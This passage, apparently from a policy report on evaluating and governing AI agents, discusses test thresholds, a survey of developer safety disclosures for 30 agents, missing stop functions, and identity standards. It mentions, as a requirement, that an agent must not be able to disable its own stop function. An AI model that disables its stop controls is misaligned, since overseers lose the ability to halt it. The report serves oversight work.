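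A fixed pass mark would also mean different things in different tests. If one supplier's agent scored 99% on easy emails and another's scored 95% on emails chosen because they had confused staff, the second agent might be better. The pass mark would then reward suppliers for choosing easy tests, and it could soon be out of date as models improved.

These arguments apply to the pass mark, but not to the test method. Whether the airline sells flights or insurance, a claimed failure rate needs enough independent runs to support it, and an attack success rate needs a stated number of attempts. Frameworks could require this information without setting an acceptable rate. They could also set some absolute requirements for every sector, such as that an agent must not be able to disable its own stop function.

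Sectors would then have to set the numerical limits. If they don't, individual companies will set them, and many of those companies want their own agents to go live. For example, a regulator or trade association for airlines could publish a set of difficult refund cases and a maximum rate of wrong payments. Airlines could still set stricter limits, but a supplier could no longer meet the standard by choosing its own test emails.

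### What developers disclose

A buyer can find out little about most agents from public documents. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 facts about each of 30 agents, using information available up to 31 December 2025. Eight of these facts concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of the 240 entries for them were empty.

| Information made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
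| A programme for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| A general AI safety framework | 15 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Isolation of the agent from other systems | 9 |
| Internal safety results | 5 |
| A system card (a published safety assessment) for the agent itself | 4 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in only one.

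Platforms for business agents, the kind of product the airline would probably buy, disclosed the least. They lacked 66% of the safety information, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. The makers of these business platforms mostly presented safety as a matter of data security and compliance. Many held certificates such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, which cover how a company protects information. These certificates help in choosing a supplier, but they don't show that an agent calculates refunds correctly or resists fraudsters.

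Four agents that could work autonomously had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. At the airline, staff might hesitate to stop an agent that pays refunds if that also meant shutting down one that answers baggage questions.

Staufer and colleagues collected documents and did not test the agents, so an empty entry doesn't prove that a developer skipped a test or left out a stop button. Some suppliers may share results privately with customers. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The survey predates disclosures such as the attack results Anthropic published in July 2026, and it excludes agents built for a single field.

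Missing evidence is a problem for a buyer even if the tests took place. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting appears insufficient and that policymakers may need to set structured requirements. Their findings support this, since developers were more willing to publish what their agents could do than how safely the agents did it. A large customer can demand test results in its contract, but a small airline has less bargaining power and would benefit more from a disclosure rule.

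### Standards in preparation

In the United States, NIST is looking for gaps in existing standards to inform its planned guidelines. It invited comments on agent security until 9 March 2026, and on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation until 2 April. It also planned listening sessions for individual sectors, which could lead to sector-specific thresholds. Its research programme includes security evaluations that consumers could use to compare agents.

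Agent identity needs this work because existing login systems are designed for one person with fixed permissions. IMDA points out that an agent may act for several people with different permissions, or create other agents to do parts of its job. Developers have begun to add OAuth 2.1, an established standard for granting access, to the Model Context Protocol. The World Economic Forum describes two proposals, the Agent Name Service and Model Context Protocol - Identity, that would give agents lasting identities. It also suggests an "agent passport" that other organisations' systems could check to see what an agent is allowed to do.

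With such a passport, the airline could verify that a customer's agent had authority to accept a voucher, but it would still have to find out whether the agent used that authority correctly. Most of the work described here concerns identity, access and security, so it is more likely to fill the gap between organisations than to produce pass marks for reliability, tests of confidence scores or minimum standards for human reviewers.
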